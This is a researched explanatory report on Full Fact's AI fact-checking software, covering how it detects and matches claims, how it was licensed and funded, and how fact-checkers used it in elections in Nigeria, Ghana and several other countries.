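# Full Fact's AI tools abroad: licensing to fact-checkers and use in elections

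## What do Full Fact's AI tools do, and how did foreign fact-checkers help build them?

Full Fact is a British charity that checks public claims, from politicians' speeches to viral posts, and publishes what it finds. It has existed since 2009, and for about a decade it has written software that searches news, broadcasts and social media for statements a fact-checker may want to examine. It licenses this software, called Full Fact AI, to fact-checkers in other countries.

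Two foreign organisations, Africa Check and Chequeado, helped develop the tools. Africa Check, which the journalist Peter Cunliffe-Jones founded in Johannesburg in 2012, has offices in South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Senegal, according to Adweknow's *Africa Check's 10 lessons on fact checking*. Chequeado is based in Buenos Aires. In its application to a support programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published online as MIT Solve's *Chequeabot*, it says it was founded in 2010 and was the first fact-checking initiative in Latin America.

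*Towards Automated Factchecking* (Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues, 2018), a joint paper by Full Fact and two British universities, divides fact-checking into four tasks: monitoring the media, spotting checkable claims, researching them and publishing the result. The first two take hours because new material appears constantly and most of it is of no use. Someone has to sit through a long debate to find a few figures. Before 2019, Full Fact picked out around 100 checkable claims a day, according to *Fact-checking automation* (Larraz, Salaverría and Serrano-Puche, 2024), an academic study that drew on interviews with Full Fact staff. Monitoring continues after a fact-check is published because speakers go on repeating the claims. Kate Wilkinson, Full Fact's senior product manager, compared these repeated claims in Poynter (2022) to weeds that a gardener has to keep pulling out.

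### From a broadcast to a fact-checker's screen

The software does much of the monitoring and claim-spotting, while people do the research and writing. Full Fact defines a claim as the checkable part of a sentence, and the system works sentence by sentence. For example, a health minister might say on a morning radio programme, "It's a pleasure to be here. Malaria deaths have halved since 2020. By 2030 we will have none."

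Users choose which sources the system collects from, including news sites, live television, podcasts and social media pages. Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025) also lists radio, online video and Hansard, the record of the British Parliament. The system turns speech into text and splits all the text into single sentences, producing about a third of a million on a typical weekday.

A language model called BERT then labels each sentence by the type of claim in it. Google Research had already trained BERT on hundreds of millions of sentences in more than 100 languages. Full Fact fine-tuned it by training it further on a smaller set of hand-labelled sentences.

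The labels follow much the same lines as the scheme that Konstantinovskiy and colleagues drew up with Full Fact's fact-checkers. That scheme had seven categories: personal experience, quantities, correlation or causation, laws and rules, predictions, other claims, and sentences with no claim at all. Eighty volunteers, whom Full Fact recruited through its newsletter, supplied 28,100 labels for 6,304 sentences from the subtitles of British political television. Where a majority agreed on the label, 55% of the sentences contained no claim. The classifier of that time, an earlier one than BERT, reached an F1 score of 0.83. (F1 combines missed claims and false alarms in one number, and a perfect system scores 1.)

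In the example, this step removes the minister's greeting because it makes no claim, and the forecast for 2030 because nobody can verify a prediction. It keeps the sentence about malaria deaths as a claim about a quantity. The step cuts a day's intake from hundreds of thousands of sentences to tens of thousands.

That is still far too many to read, so the system sorts them by topic and speaker. Full Fact trained a separate classifier on 10,000 labelled articles to assign any of 17 topics, such as health or education. Other models identify who is making the claim, which is difficult because people are referred to in different ways. "Johnson", "the PM" and "BoJo" once all meant Boris Johnson. The malaria sentence is labelled with a claim type, a topic and the minister's name, along with a score for how likely it is to be worth checking.

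The next step is claim matching, which looks for an earlier fact-check of the same claim. A language model converts each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Sentences with similar meanings should have vectors that point in similar directions. Full Fact found that this method often confused different people or places. For example, a fact-check of the invented claim "deaths from malaria are down 50%" should match the minister's sentence, but not if it was about a neighbouring country. Full Fact therefore added a component that recognises names and another that tags parts of speech, and trained a neural network to estimate the likelihood of a true match.

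The system has little margin for error. News Machines, a newsletter, reported in 2025 that it makes 10 million sentence comparisons a day, of which only dozens are genuine matches. If just one comparison in 100,000 produced a false match, there would be about a hundred wrong alerts a day, probably more than the correct ones.

In the last step, a human fact-checker sees the malaria sentence on a web dashboard, follows the link to the recording and decides whether to pursue the claim. If the system has found an earlier fact-check, she still has to check whether newer figures have made it out of date. Full Fact says it never uses a model to judge whether a claim is true, because that requires knowledge of the world and reasoning that no model reliably provides.

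Users get a morning list of the claims most worth checking, along with three tools. The search tool lets them search all the monitored media by keyword and narrow the results by speaker, party or kind of source, for instance to see everything one minister has said lately about malaria. The alerts tool notifies them when somebody repeats a claim they have already checked. The real-time tool transcribes a debate or speech as it happens and applies the same labels and matching to the transcript, so a fact-checker can react while the speaker is still on air. It also works on long recordings, so people don't have to listen to the whole thing.

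### Generative models and the ranking of harm

Full Fact has since added generative models, the kind behind chatbots, to the matching step. The main benefit is that new languages are easier to add. To train a conventional matcher, people have to assemble pairs of sentences and mark whether each pair makes the same claim, and each new language needs its own set of pairs. A generative model has already learned the general patterns of language from billions of sentences, and Full Fact reports that it needs far fewer examples to learn the task. That reduces hand-labelling, so a small charity can more easily arrange it with fact-checkers who speak the language. For Arabic, Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking* describes how local fact-checkers still had to annotate sentences and review output across dialects.

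Full Fact now also uses generative models to rank claims by importance, because a list of tens of thousands of claims is not much help to a newsroom of five people. This is a change from 2018, when Konstantinovskiy and colleagues deliberately left importance out of their definition of a claim. They thought it was subjective and changeable, and best left to fact-checkers.

According to News Machines, Full Fact launched a system in May 2025 that uses keyword lists to find passages on chosen topics and then a generative model to rank the claims. Claims rank higher if they affect many people and are specific and measurable. The minister's malaria figure would score well on both criteria. Full Fact has also built a prototype, based on Google's Gemini model, that picks out potentially harmful health claims in long videos.

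A further score estimates harm. It weighs how wrong a claim is, how believable it sounds and how likely it is to make people act, as Nyariki (2025), in *The UK’s fact-checkers are sending their AI to help Americans cover elections*, reports. The method comes from Cunliffe-Jones, Africa Check's founder, who studied 250 false or misleading claims and compared those that had led to real damage with similar ones that had not. Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact checking what matters*, sets out three questions for a fact-checker to ask in order:

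1. Would the claim, if believed, give people a substantially false understanding of the facts?
2. Do enough people believe it to cause a particular harm if they act on it?
3. Do those people have the means and the motive to act, now or after more repetition?

How many people must believe a falsehood for it to do harm depends on the type of harm. One believer can attack a restaurant, but a damaging consumer boycott takes thousands. Cunliffe-Jones also allows for exceptions where a falsehood does harm even though nobody believes it, such as when it distresses someone who has already been through a trauma.

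Full Fact, Africa Check and the news agency AFP tried the method for six months in 2024. *Trial finds predictive model helps fact-checkers identify false claims*, an account from CAMRI, the research institute where Cunliffe-Jones was a visiting researcher, describes two questionnaires. The first has seven questions to answer provisionally before a fact-check, and the second has fourteen to answer afterwards. Two doctoral researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison studied the trial. They found that the first questionnaire helped teams set aside claims with little potential for harm, but that it was difficult to get different people and organisations to apply the model consistently. Cunliffe-Jones says the predictions still need to be independently compared with real outcomes.

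The trial provides little evidence about the automatic score, since its participants were people filling in questionnaires. The software's task is arguably harder, because it has to estimate how wrong a claim is before anyone has checked it. This is hard to reconcile with Full Fact's rule against asking a model for a verdict. Nyariki does not explain how the score avoids this conflict, but he says users can choose whether to turn on the harm ranking.

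### The Google grant and the joint work

Full Fact was working with Africa Check and Chequeado before it received any large grant. It first received money from Google for automation in 2016, and Google News Initiative's *Scaling fact checking with Artificial Intelligence* puts the amount at €50,000. In 2017 Mevan Babakar, who worked on the tools at Full Fact, explained the choice of partners in *Full Fact is developing two new tools for automated fact-checking*. Britain has live television subtitles and official statistics that a program can query directly. Full Fact wanted tools that would also work in places without them, so it tried its ideas with these partners.

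In May 2019 the three organisations and the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, won a grant from the Google AI Impact Challenge, a competition run by the company's philanthropic arm, Google.org. They were one of 20 winners from more than 2,600 applicants and were to share $2 million over three years, as Full Fact (2019) announced. Press Gazette reported at the time that they had yet to settle how to divide it. Google.org also lent seven employees, its Google.org Fellows, under a scheme that places staff with non-profits full-time for up to six months. (Google withdrew its support for Full Fact's AI work in 2025.)

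Full Fact's staff told Larraz and colleagues that engineers and fact-checkers from three continents developed the tools together, and that journalists labelled the data used to train the models. This labelling, which drew on the journalists' judgement, was the foreign partners' clearest contribution. The Fellows worked on grouping claims by speaker and topic and on finding similar claims that were worded differently.

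The first results came in July 2020. Full Fact's *How we’re using AI to scale up global fact checking* (2020) mentions an Africa Check article on a claim found by the AI, which contributed to a South African debate about health care. In Argentina, it says, half of each week's fact-checks dealt with claims that "AI tools" had identified. In Computing's *Scaling up fact checking*, Andy Dudfield, Full Fact's head of AI, put the comparable share for Africa Check at 25%. He credited Full Fact's models with finding those claims but did not say what period the figure covered.

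The best-known figure comes from the spring of 2021, when Full Fact's *How AI helps us detect 100,000 potential claims a day* (2021) reported a thousandfold increase over its earlier capacity. That fits the 100 or so claims a day from before 2019, but the two numbers count different things. The 100,000 are sentences that a model has labelled as containing a claim, and hardly any of them will ever be fact-checked. The figure therefore measures how much the system can read, not how many more falsehoods anyone corrected.

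Full Fact said that its partners in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Argentina had all published fact-checks with the help of these techniques. Floodpage (2021) listed English, French, Portuguese and Spanish as the working languages in *How fact checkers and Google.org are fighting misinformation*, written for Google.

### Chequeado's part, and its own software

Chequeado led the Spanish-language side of the project. Its executive director, Pablo Fernández, presented the joint work alongside Wilkinson at a fact-checkers' conference in June 2022. In *What is the future of automated fact-checking?*, Abels (2022) reports that Chequeado had used the prototype internally to check presidential speeches. The prototype then had three parts: claim detection, claim matching and a statistics checker that compared claims with official data. The statistics checker covered only inflation and unemployment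 in 2022, and Full Fact's 2025 description of its tools does not mention it.

Chequeado also had its own software, Chequeabot, before the grant. *Welcoming AI! … and Turning it Into an Unprecedented Ally*, by Zommer, who was then Chequeado's general director, dates the platform to 2016; other accounts give 2018. Like Full Fact's tools, it finds checkable claims, recognises ones that fact-checkers have already dealt with and transcribes live events. A 2021 Poynter article cites a 2019 estimate that about one in five of Chequeado's fact-checks started from a claim that Chequeabot had found. In a later application to MIT Solve, Chequeado put the share at 50%, citing a Chequeabot dashboard. Full Fact's figure of "half" for Argentina in 2020 may well describe Chequeabot, so it is weak evidence for Full Fact's own tools.

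How much code the two systems ever shared is unclear. Poynter wrote in July 2022 that Chequeado and Africa Check were "implementing versions of the same technology". Larraz and colleagues likewise say that the three organisations share technology, but also that each relies on its own developments. In the MIT Solve application, Chequeado lists the Google grant among its sources of support, but says that Chequeabot runs on models Chequeado trained itself, open-source models and, for some tasks, outside services. The application does not name Full Fact as a supplier.

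No source states whether Chequeado still uses Full Fact's tools, but the evidence suggests it does not. When two of its directors, Sohr and Piccato (2024), described their work with AI, they credited Chequeabot and mentioned Full Fact only as one of several innovators elsewhere. PoliticsHome's 2024 list of countries using the tools omits Argentina. Full Fact (2025) lists English, French and Arabic as the languages in which fact-checkers have used its tools, but not Spanish or Portuguese. Chequeado has also kept building its own tools. JournalismAI's *Chequeado* describes the most recent, a writing and checking assistant that works inside Google Docs.

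## What do licensees pay and receive, and how many are there?

Chequeado built its own software. Fact-checkers who would rather not do that can apply to Full Fact for access to its tools.

Around 2020, Google News Initiative told fact-checkers around the world that they could sign up for Full Fact's software for free. The charity was charging at least some users by 2022, when it first listed income from AI sales. It now offers the software "via a paid licence", according to its services page.

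Full Fact does not appear to publish a price list. Chukwu (2025), in *5 AI-powered fact-checking tools for journalists*, gives the cost as "custom pricing" and says interested users can request a demonstration. The same guide lists Meedan Check, a platform for handling questions and tips the public sends through messaging apps, at $400 a month for the business plan and $2,900 for the enterprise plan, each with a $150 activation fee.

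How much an organisation pays Full Fact seems to depend partly on whether someone else will cover the cost. Full Fact offered American newsrooms subsidised licences ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, Nyariki reports. In 2023 and 2024, a Google grant helped provide the tools to fact-checkers abroad during their countries' elections, according to Full Fact's *Report of the Trustees and Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2024.

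Some users are not fact-checkers. PoliticsHome's 2024 article *New AI Tool Lets You Test Whether Politicians Repeat False Claims* mentions charities and research and advocacy groups that monitor false claims about their own subjects. The Office for Statistics Regulation, a British watchdog, has used the tools to find people misusing official figures.

### What comes with access

Applicants start with an online form. Full Fact asks which countries and languages they work in, how many people would use the tools and what for. It also asks whether they would take part in regular user testing and whether they have been verified by the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), the Poynter Institute body that accredits fact-checkers. The form mentions no price.

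Another question is about ClaimReview, a standard set of tags that fact-checkers add to their web pages so that other programs can find their fact-checks. Full Fact's system uses the tags to collect the fact-checks it needs for claim matching, so Full Fact offers to help applicants add the tags.

The tags used to bring fact-checkers a second benefit because Google showed the claim and the verdict in its search results. Google dropped that display in June 2025, according to Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025). Apart from the matching tool, a new licensee now has less reason to add the tags.

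Full Fact then sets up accounts and media sources for the licensee and trains its staff. Nyariki reports that the sessions for American newsrooms are short. Full Fact also trained fact-checkers in Ghana before the election there (Full Fact, 2024).

Longer-term support is most fully described for the Arab Fact-Checking Network, which Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism (ARIJ) leads. Full Fact presents that partnership as a model for new regions and says it emphasised "collaboration, training, and continuous feedback". Besides money, licensees in such a partnership contribute work, such as the annotation and review that the Arab fact-checkers did.

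Full Fact does not appear to have published the licence agreement, so it is unclear how long a licence runs, how much support a user can expect after the first sessions, or how much notice Full Fact must give before ending access.

### Sales and grants

Full Fact sells licences through its subsidiary, Full Fact Services Ltd, which also sells training courses and checks posts for Meta, the owner of Facebook. Licence fees have brought in far less than Google's grants for the same tools:

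| Year | AI sales listed | Google grants for "Full Fact AI" | Full Fact's total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | £6,000 | £483,819 (two grants) | £2,547,541 |
| 2023 | £10,822 | £522,632 | £2,643,646 |
| 2024 | £93,474 (ARIJ only) | £443,482 | £2,915,195 |
| 2025 | None listed | £205,978 | £3,054,478 |

The figures for sales and grants and the total for 2025 come from *Funding*, a page on Full Fact's website. The other totals come from the trustees' reports for 2022, 2023 and 2024. The Google figures for 2023 and 2024 match the accounts to within a pound.

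Adding up the grants column would probably count £285,128 twice. That was one of the two grants listed for 2022, and the accounts show the same sum carried over from 2022 and released as income in 2023, so the £522,632 for 2023 most likely includes it.

The sales column, by contrast, may leave some sales out. Full Fact used to name every donor who gave more than £5,000 a year, but the threshold is now £25,000. Sales as small as those of 2022 and 2023 would no longer appear.

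By a rough estimate from the accounts, Full Fact Services earned about £112,000 from AI tools in 2024. That is what remains of its £497,555 income after subtracting £353,475 from Meta for fact-checking and £31,934 from training courses. (The same subtraction for 2023 comes within about £2,400 of the sales that Full Fact listed.) ARIJ paid £93,474, so all other customers together paid around £19,000.

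Full Fact counted 45 organisations using the tools in 2024, and about 25 of them probably came through the Arab network. If so, the other 20 or so paid less than £1,000 each on average, and many presumably paid nothing.

ARIJ's payment is the closest thing to a public price. It averages roughly £3,700 for each of 25 organisations, but Full Fact does not say what period it covered or whether it included adapting the software to Arabic. The payment probably did not cover the full cost, since the network's members lost access when Google's funding ended.

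Other funders have paid for particular groups of users. The Newton and Rochelle Becker Charitable Trust gave £38,768 in 2024 for "Full Fact AI for U.S. fact checkers", the year before the offer of subsidised licences. In 2025 Facebook UK gave £64,167 for "Full Fact AI for Fact Checkers in Africa". This was more than any listed sale except ARIJ's, but Full Fact does not say how many organisations the money covered.

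Google's grants paid for both building and running the product. In 2024 Full Fact recorded £294,895 of software development as an asset. The salary costs it transferred from four Google grants to create this asset add up to the same amount, to within a pound. The accounts class the software as "unrestricted", so the trustees can use it for any of the charity's purposes.

### How many organisations use the tools?

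Full Fact's *Annual Review 2025* gives the latest annual count of its users as 29 organisations in 14 countries. Undated web pages, including Full Fact's *How we use AI in our editorial work*, give larger numbers, but the published counts don't all measure the same thing.

| Date | Organisations | Countries | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Not given | 6 | Countries where Full Fact shared the technology with non-profit fact-checkers | Full Fact, trustees' report |
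| 2023 | Not given | 9 | Countries of the 160-plus individual fact-checkers who used the tools | Full Fact, trustees' report |
| 2024 | 45 | 26 | Fact-checking organisations that used the tools that year | Full Fact, trustees' report |
| 2025 | Not given | 40 | Countries where anyone has ever used the tools | Full Fact, annual report on misinformation |
| November 2025 | More than 40 | Over 30 | Organisations that have ever used the tools | Nyariki |
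| 2025 | 29 | 14 | Organisations that used the tools that year | Full Fact, annual review |
| Undated | Over 45 | 30 | Organisations that have ever used the tools | Full Fact, page on editorial use of AI |
| Undated | Over 40 | 30 | Organisations said to use the tools daily | Full Fact, page on its AI tools |

The safest comparison is between 2024 and 2025, because both figures cover organisations that used the tools within a single year. Between those years, the number of organisations fell by about a third and the number of countries by nearly half. The fall among fact-checkers may be larger, since the 2024 figure counts only fact-checking organisations and the 2025 figure may include other kinds.

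The loss of the Arab network could explain the whole drop, although Full Fact gives no breakdown. The election calendar may also have contributed, since fact-checkers used the tools to monitor 12 national elections in 2024, an unusually busy year.

The earlier annual figures are less comparable, but they suggest that use spread from a handful of countries in 2022 and 2023 to 26 in 2024. "Shared with", the wording in the 2022 report, is a weaker claim than "used by". The 2023 figure of 160 refers to people, so comparing it with the 45 organisations of 2024 does not show that use shrank.

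Cumulative figures include organisations that tried the tools once and left, so "over 45 organisations" and 29 in the latest year can both be true. The cumulative figures don't show how many licensees Full Fact has now.

The figure of 40 countries is harder to explain, since other cumulative counts give 30 or "over 30". Full Fact may not count countries the same way each time. Africa Check, for example, could count as one country or as four. Full Fact does not say which method it uses, or whether every total includes Britain.

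The claim that the tools are used daily in 30 countries is the least reliable. A country with daily users also counts towards the annual total, so the daily figure should not be higher than the annual one. But 30 is more than Full Fact reported for either 2024 or 2025. The figure looks like a cumulative total relabelled as daily use.

Full Fact and the Spanish fact-checker Maldita are also building a tool called Prebunking at Scale with more than 40 European fact-checking organisations. Full Fact reports these partners separately from the users of its existing tools. The new tool looks for signs of emerging false narratives so that fact-checkers can warn the public early. Its first version works in five languages.

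### The end of Google's support

On 16 October 2025, Full Fact (2025) announced that Google had ended its support. The charity had received more than £1 million from Google in 2024, "either directly or via funds the company supports", out of a total income of £2.9 million. The Google grants Full Fact lists for that year total £848,507, so the rest presumably came through other organisations. In their report for 2024, which the auditor signed in September 2025, the trustees had already warned that income from internet companies in 2026 was uncertain.

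Full Fact thinks that decisions by Google and other large American technology companies are "influenced by the perceived need to please the current US administration". The timing is consistent with this view, because Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in January 2025, just before Donald Trump returned to office.

The main Google grant for the tools may simply have reached its planned end, since the accounts date it 2022–25. Full Fact says that Google cut some funding and declined to renew the rest, but doesn't say which grants were cut and which were not renewed. A decision not to renew could still have been political. Neither Nyariki's article nor *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss of £1m* (Tobitt, 2026) quotes a response from Google.

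At the end of 2025 Full Fact cut 11 posts, about a quarter of its workforce. Mark Frankel, its head of public affairs, told Tobitt that the charity had kept all its main activities but was probably producing fewer fact-checks than a year earlier.

The total in the 2025 accounts was higher than in 2024, so it does not show the damage. Full Fact still received Google money that year, including £205,978 for the tools and £154,131 for work on fact-check data. New income also helped, such as £259,726 from the European Fact-Checking Standards Network for Prebunking at Scale. In 2026 the charity won £400,000 from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, but that grant is for a benchmark to test the accuracy of chatbots and similar models.

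Frankel said Full Fact kept the intellectual property in its AI tools and could continue developing them. He still hopes that Google will return as a funder.

The trustees plan to sell more licences. Sales would have to grow a great deal to fill the gap, because Google's main grant for the tools in 2024 was about four times that year's estimated AI sales. Most of those sales came from ARIJ, whose members no longer have access.

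## How were the tools used in Nigeria's 2023 election and in later votes?

Before Google withdrew its support, its money helped get the tools to fact-checkers covering elections abroad. The best-documented case is Nigeria's 2023 general election, when voters chose a president and National Assembly on 25 February and state governors and assemblies on 18 March.

Twelve newsrooms, research bodies and fact-checking organisations covered both votes as the Nigerian Fact-Checkers' Coalition. Three of them, Africa Check, Dubawa and FactCheckHub, had IFCN accreditation and were Full Fact's partners for the election. Dubawa is a West African project of the Centre for Journalism Innovation and Development, and FactCheckHub belongs to the International Centre for Investigative Reporting, a Nigerian non-profit. The three paid for the coalition's activities themselves, according to the Reuters Institute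 (2023), while Google's grant funded the work with the tools.

### Nigeria before the vote

Five days before the presidential election, Wilkinson (2023) published the first figures in a Google blog post, *Nigerian fact checkers fight election misinformation with Full Fact's AI Tools*. Wilkinson wrote that 23 Nigerian fact-checkers had received accounts and training. On an average day, the software gave them over 40,000 checkable claims from more than 80 media sources. The teams were assessing 25 claims. Wilkinson told Poynter (2023) that they had identified "over 30" by 24 February.

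The 40,000 is a daily figure, but the 25 is a running total, so the teams had picked a smaller share of claims than the two numbers suggest. They had picked one in 1,600 if we count only a single day's claims, or about one in 22,000 if they had been using the tools for two weeks.

Users filtered the 40,000 claims by keyword, claim type and speaker rather than reading them all, and most probably never appeared on anyone's screen. Fact-checkers had to decide what to search for, which results mattered and whether they were true. Full Fact had not yet launched the generative model that ranks claims by importance, so people made most of those judgements.

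The 23 people had found only 25 claims between them, little more than one each. They may have been new to the software or have been finding most of their claims elsewhere. Wilkinson does not say when they started or how many of the claims led to a published fact-check.

The real-time tool had its first Nigerian trial on 15 February, during a live fact-check of a debate between candidates for governor of Lagos State. No results from the trial seem to have been published, so it is unclear how many claims the tool flagged or how well it transcribed the speakers. A misheard figure could expose fact-checkers to attack. David Ajikobi, Africa Check's Nigeria editor, told Poynter that politicians and their supporters sometimes attack fact-checkers over what they consider an error.

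Ajikobi and two other Nigerian editors praised the tools in a joint statement, which Dubawa published on its website. The statement must have come out before the vote, because Techeconomy's reprint, *How Full Fact AI tools assist Nigerian fact checkers fight election misinformation*, is dated 17 February.

Kemi Busari, Dubawa's editor, said he used the tools for "searching for claims and even identifying persistent spreaders of falsehood". Opeyemi Kehinde, FactCheckHub's editor, said they made it easy for the coalition's team to find claims. He also called the platform handy for checking debates live, but said of live transcription that "we hope to utilise" it "in the days before the election". Ajikobi said the tools had "boosted the coalition's resolve" to reduce the spread of misinformation.

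Busari and Kehinde described real use, at least of the search tool. Kehinde's remark about transcription partly described a plan, and Ajikobi's comment was about morale. Ajikobi's comment also appears in Wilkinson's article, and both his and Busari's appear in Poynter's. The wording is almost identical each time, so the repeats add no new testimony.

### Nigeria after the vote

Two coalition members later confirmed that fact-checkers had used the tools in the election. Ajikobi told the magazine Inkstick in March 2023 that the tools had been a game-changer, but he was not a neutral judge because his organisation had helped to develop them.

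Hannah Ajakaiye had less of a stake in the software. She runs FactsMatterNG, a media literacy initiative that belonged to the coalition but was not one of Full Fact's three named partners. In IJNet's *Combating disinformation around Nigeria's 2023 election* (2023), she says Full Fact's technology supplemented the coalition's election-day situation room and "assisted the live fact-checking effort". She says fact-checkers could transcribe speeches and get more information in real time. Hers is the most specific account from after the vote, though it includes no figures.

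Dubawa's *Typological analysis of fact-checking by the Nigeria Fact-checkers’ Coalition* counts 127 claims that the coalition fact-checked, 83 around the presidential vote and 44 around the governorship vote. Thirty-one people produced the fact-checks, working in person and remotely, with situation rooms in Lagos and Abuja. The analysis does not mention Full Fact's tools, and neither does Nieman Lab's *The Nigeria Fact-Checkers’ Coalition showed how collaborative journalism can work* (2023), which names Slack and Gmail as the tools that helped fact-checkers get claims to verify.

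Dividing the 25 or 30 claims that Wilkinson mentioned by the coalition's 127 would not give the tools' share, because those claims came before 24 February, when the coalition's count starts. Some of them may never have become fact-checks.

According to Dubawa, 69 of the 127 claims were videos, 41 were images and only 17 were mainly text. About 70% came from Twitter. Full Fact's system works on sentences, so it could have helped with some of these claims much more than with others.

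Two claims from the election show the difference between labelling statements and tracing photographs. Bola Tinubu, who went on to win the presidency, said that voter cards had expiry dates, which FactCheckHub found to be false. Full Fact's software could label a statement like that in a transcript or news report. The other claim involved photographs of a bloodied Olumide Oworu, an actor said to be standing for the Lagos legislature, whose supporters said that political opponents had attacked him. The coalition found that one of the pictures came from a film production, as Nieman Lab reports. The software might have picked up a caption about the attack, but tracing a photograph is a separate task, for which Ajakaiye used reverse image search.

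Later in 2023 the Reuters Institute interviewed people from five organisations in the coalition, including Kehinde and Busari. Its article does not mention Full Fact's tools, but the organisations may still have used them. The interviews were about strategy and impact, and the article covers each organisation in a few paragraphs.

Some of what the two editors said is consistent with their earlier comments about the tools. Kehinde described live checks of debates and town halls, for which he had hoped to use transcription. Busari described "Caution Cards", which warned the public about accounts that kept spreading falsehoods. In February he had said he used the tools to find such people. But he also said that members of the public sent Dubawa claims to check over WhatsApp, Twitter and Instagram, and he did not connect the cards to any software.

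Full Fact said in its trustees' report for 2023 that the tools automatically identified over 300 "statements of misinformation", but it did not break that number down by country. Nyariki wrote in 2025 that Nigerian fact-checkers had used the tools to track and debunk viral claims in real time, but gave no count. It seems safe to say that coalition members used the search and transcription tools, but it is unknown how many of their fact-checks started with those tools.

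Full Fact (2023) says its AI team also supported fact-checkers monitoring the 2023 elections in Liberia and the Democratic Republic of Congo, but does not describe how they used the tools.

### South Africa, Ghana, Tunisia and Algeria in 2024

The system monitored 64 million sentences in 2024, up from 36 million the year before. Those totals include Full Fact's own monitoring in Britain. Most of what is known about how the tools were used in African elections in 2024 comes from an article Full Fact published on 13 December, which includes comments from users.

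In South Africa, Africa Check used live transcription for the manifesto launches of the African National Congress, the Democratic Alliance, the Economic Freedom Fighters and Rise Mzansi. Cayley Clifford, Africa Check's deputy chief editor, said the tools "really cut down the time" it takes to listen to speeches and transcribe the claims. They also let her team see which claims fact-checkers had already found false. She did not say how much time the tools saved or how many claims the team then checked.

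Full Fact used its software in a similar way in the UK that summer. Full Fact's *The AI Election* (2024) reports that the software found 576 predictions and 88 claims about quantities in the Labour Party's 1,602-sentence manifesto. A fact-checker in a hurry could set the predictions aside and start with the 88 claims about quantities. Full Fact has not published comparable figures for the South African launches, which would show how much reading the tools saved there.

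Ghana's December general election is the best-documented use of the tools in 2024. Three organisations, Fact-Check Ghana, Dubawa Ghana and GhanaFact, formed a coalition for the election. MyJoyOnline's *Ghana's new fact-checking coalition gears up for election season* reports that the US Embassy and the Google News Initiative funded the coalition, and that Full Fact gave it access to the tools. Full Fact trained 25 Ghanaian fact-checkers and set the tools to monitor 10 local radio stations.

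Full Fact reports that in two weeks the software found 12 repeats of a single false claim on radio, YouTube and Twitter. The claim was that more than 5 million students had benefited from Ghana's free senior high school programme. This is the best published example of claim matching in a foreign election, because Full Fact gives the claim, the period and the number of repeats. It would be more informative if Full Fact also gave the number of false alerts or said what the fact-checkers did about the repeats.

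The only other election count Full Fact gives is from Britain, where the tools identified 674 repeated claims during the 2024 general election, according to its trustees' report. The British and Ghanaian figures are not comparable, because the first covers every claim that matched and the second covers a single claim over a fortnight.

People still did much of the monitoring in Ghana. The Media Foundation for West Africa, which runs Fact-Check Ghana, planned to deploy 30 trained media monitors and 20 regional fact-checkers, according to GhanaWeb's *2024 Election* (2024). These are probably the 50 journalists who Full Fact says worked with the coalition and over 100 media houses, in 45 Ghanaian languages. Fact-checkers were using the software in English, French and Arabic that year, so broadcasts in Ghanaian languages presumably needed human listeners.

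Kwaku Krobea Asante of Fact-Check Ghana called Full Fact AI "a great resource" during the campaign. He said his team sometimes missed important issues, especially on broadcast channels and social media. He also called the platform "one of the tools we are relying on", which seems accurate given how much larger the whole operation was.

Fact-Check Ghana's *Ghana Fact-Checking Coalition launches report about lessons on countering electoral disinformation* lists Full Fact AI among the supporters of the coalition's work. In its post-election report, the Ghana Fact-checking Coalition (2025) describes situation rooms in Accra and Tamale, where it and its partners combined technology with a network of journalists on the ground.

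Rabeb Aloui, director of the fact-checking organisation BN Check, called the tools "invaluable" in the Tunisian and Algerian presidential elections and said they allowed her organisation to make better use of its staff. In Algeria, the tools supported fact-checks on army deployments, election results and trust in state institutions. In Tunisia, they supported fact-checks on fuel prices, pay for teachers and other education workers, and the bombing of an airport in Beirut.

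That last subject had little to do with who should govern Tunisia. Full Fact evidently counts ordinary news monitoring during a campaign as election support. This monitoring is useful, but it is broader than checking candidates' claims. Full Fact gives no number of fact-checks for either election.

### Seven African elections and twelve national ones

The December article lists South Africa, Namibia, Nigeria, Ghana, Senegal, Algeria and Tunisia under the heading "Seven African elections supported with Full Fact AI". But the text above the list refers to seven African *organisations* that used the tools to monitor elections. The two counts could both be correct, since three organisations covered Ghana, while Africa Check has offices in several of the other countries and BN Check covered two elections. Full Fact may instead have confused the two counts.

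Nigeria is on the list although it held no presidential or other general election in 2024. It did hold separate elections for state governors, and the Nigerian coalition worked on at least one of them. allAfrica's *Nigeria fact-checkers' coalition sets up Situation Rooms to fight false news* (2024) reports that the coalition opened situation rooms in Abuja and Lagos for the Edo State vote on 21 September. Its members also examined claims from a debate between the candidates, according to Dubawa's *LIVE FACT-CHECK* (2024). RoundCheck (2024), a Nigerian fact-checking platform, reported that the coalition then planned to cover Ondo State's election in November.

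The election was therefore most likely Edo's, though it could have been Ondo's. None of these three accounts links Full Fact's tools to either vote, so this inference is based on the election dates and the coalition's earlier use of the software. Full Fact might also have carried Nigeria over from 2023 by mistake, but that seems less likely because the list omits Liberia and the Democratic Republic of Congo, the other two countries where Full Fact reported election use that year.

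Full Fact says on its page about the tools that they supported fact-checkers monitoring 12 national elections in 2024, but it doesn't name the countries. The African list accounts for only six, because a vote for a state governor is not a national election. Britain's general election makes seven if Full Fact counted its own work. At least five are therefore unidentified. The American presidential election may be one of them, since a charitable trust gave Full Fact money that year to provide the tools to fact-checkers in the United States.

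The total of 12 elections may well be correct, but outsiders cannot check it without a list of them. It also does not measure how heavily anyone used the tools. A team that followed ten radio stations for weeks and a team that transcribed one speech would each add one election to the count.

### The offer to American newsrooms

In November 2025, a year before the American midterm elections, Full Fact invited newsrooms in the United States to test the tools. Nyariki reports that the offer included subsidised licences and was open to everyone from local teams to national networks. Wilkinson, who led the outreach, said newsrooms could monitor election claims at scale without hiring engineers. Lucas Graves, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, called the expansion "well-timed" because the threat from online misinformation was evolving fast while newsrooms' resources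 shrank. He said most newsrooms had little experience of tracking and prioritising misinformation.

However, the market was shrinking. Several outlets had cut back because Meta ended its American fact-checking programme, and nearly a third of the accredited organisations had closed. Those that remained had good reason to want time-saving software, but they had less money to pay for it and fewer people to learn it.

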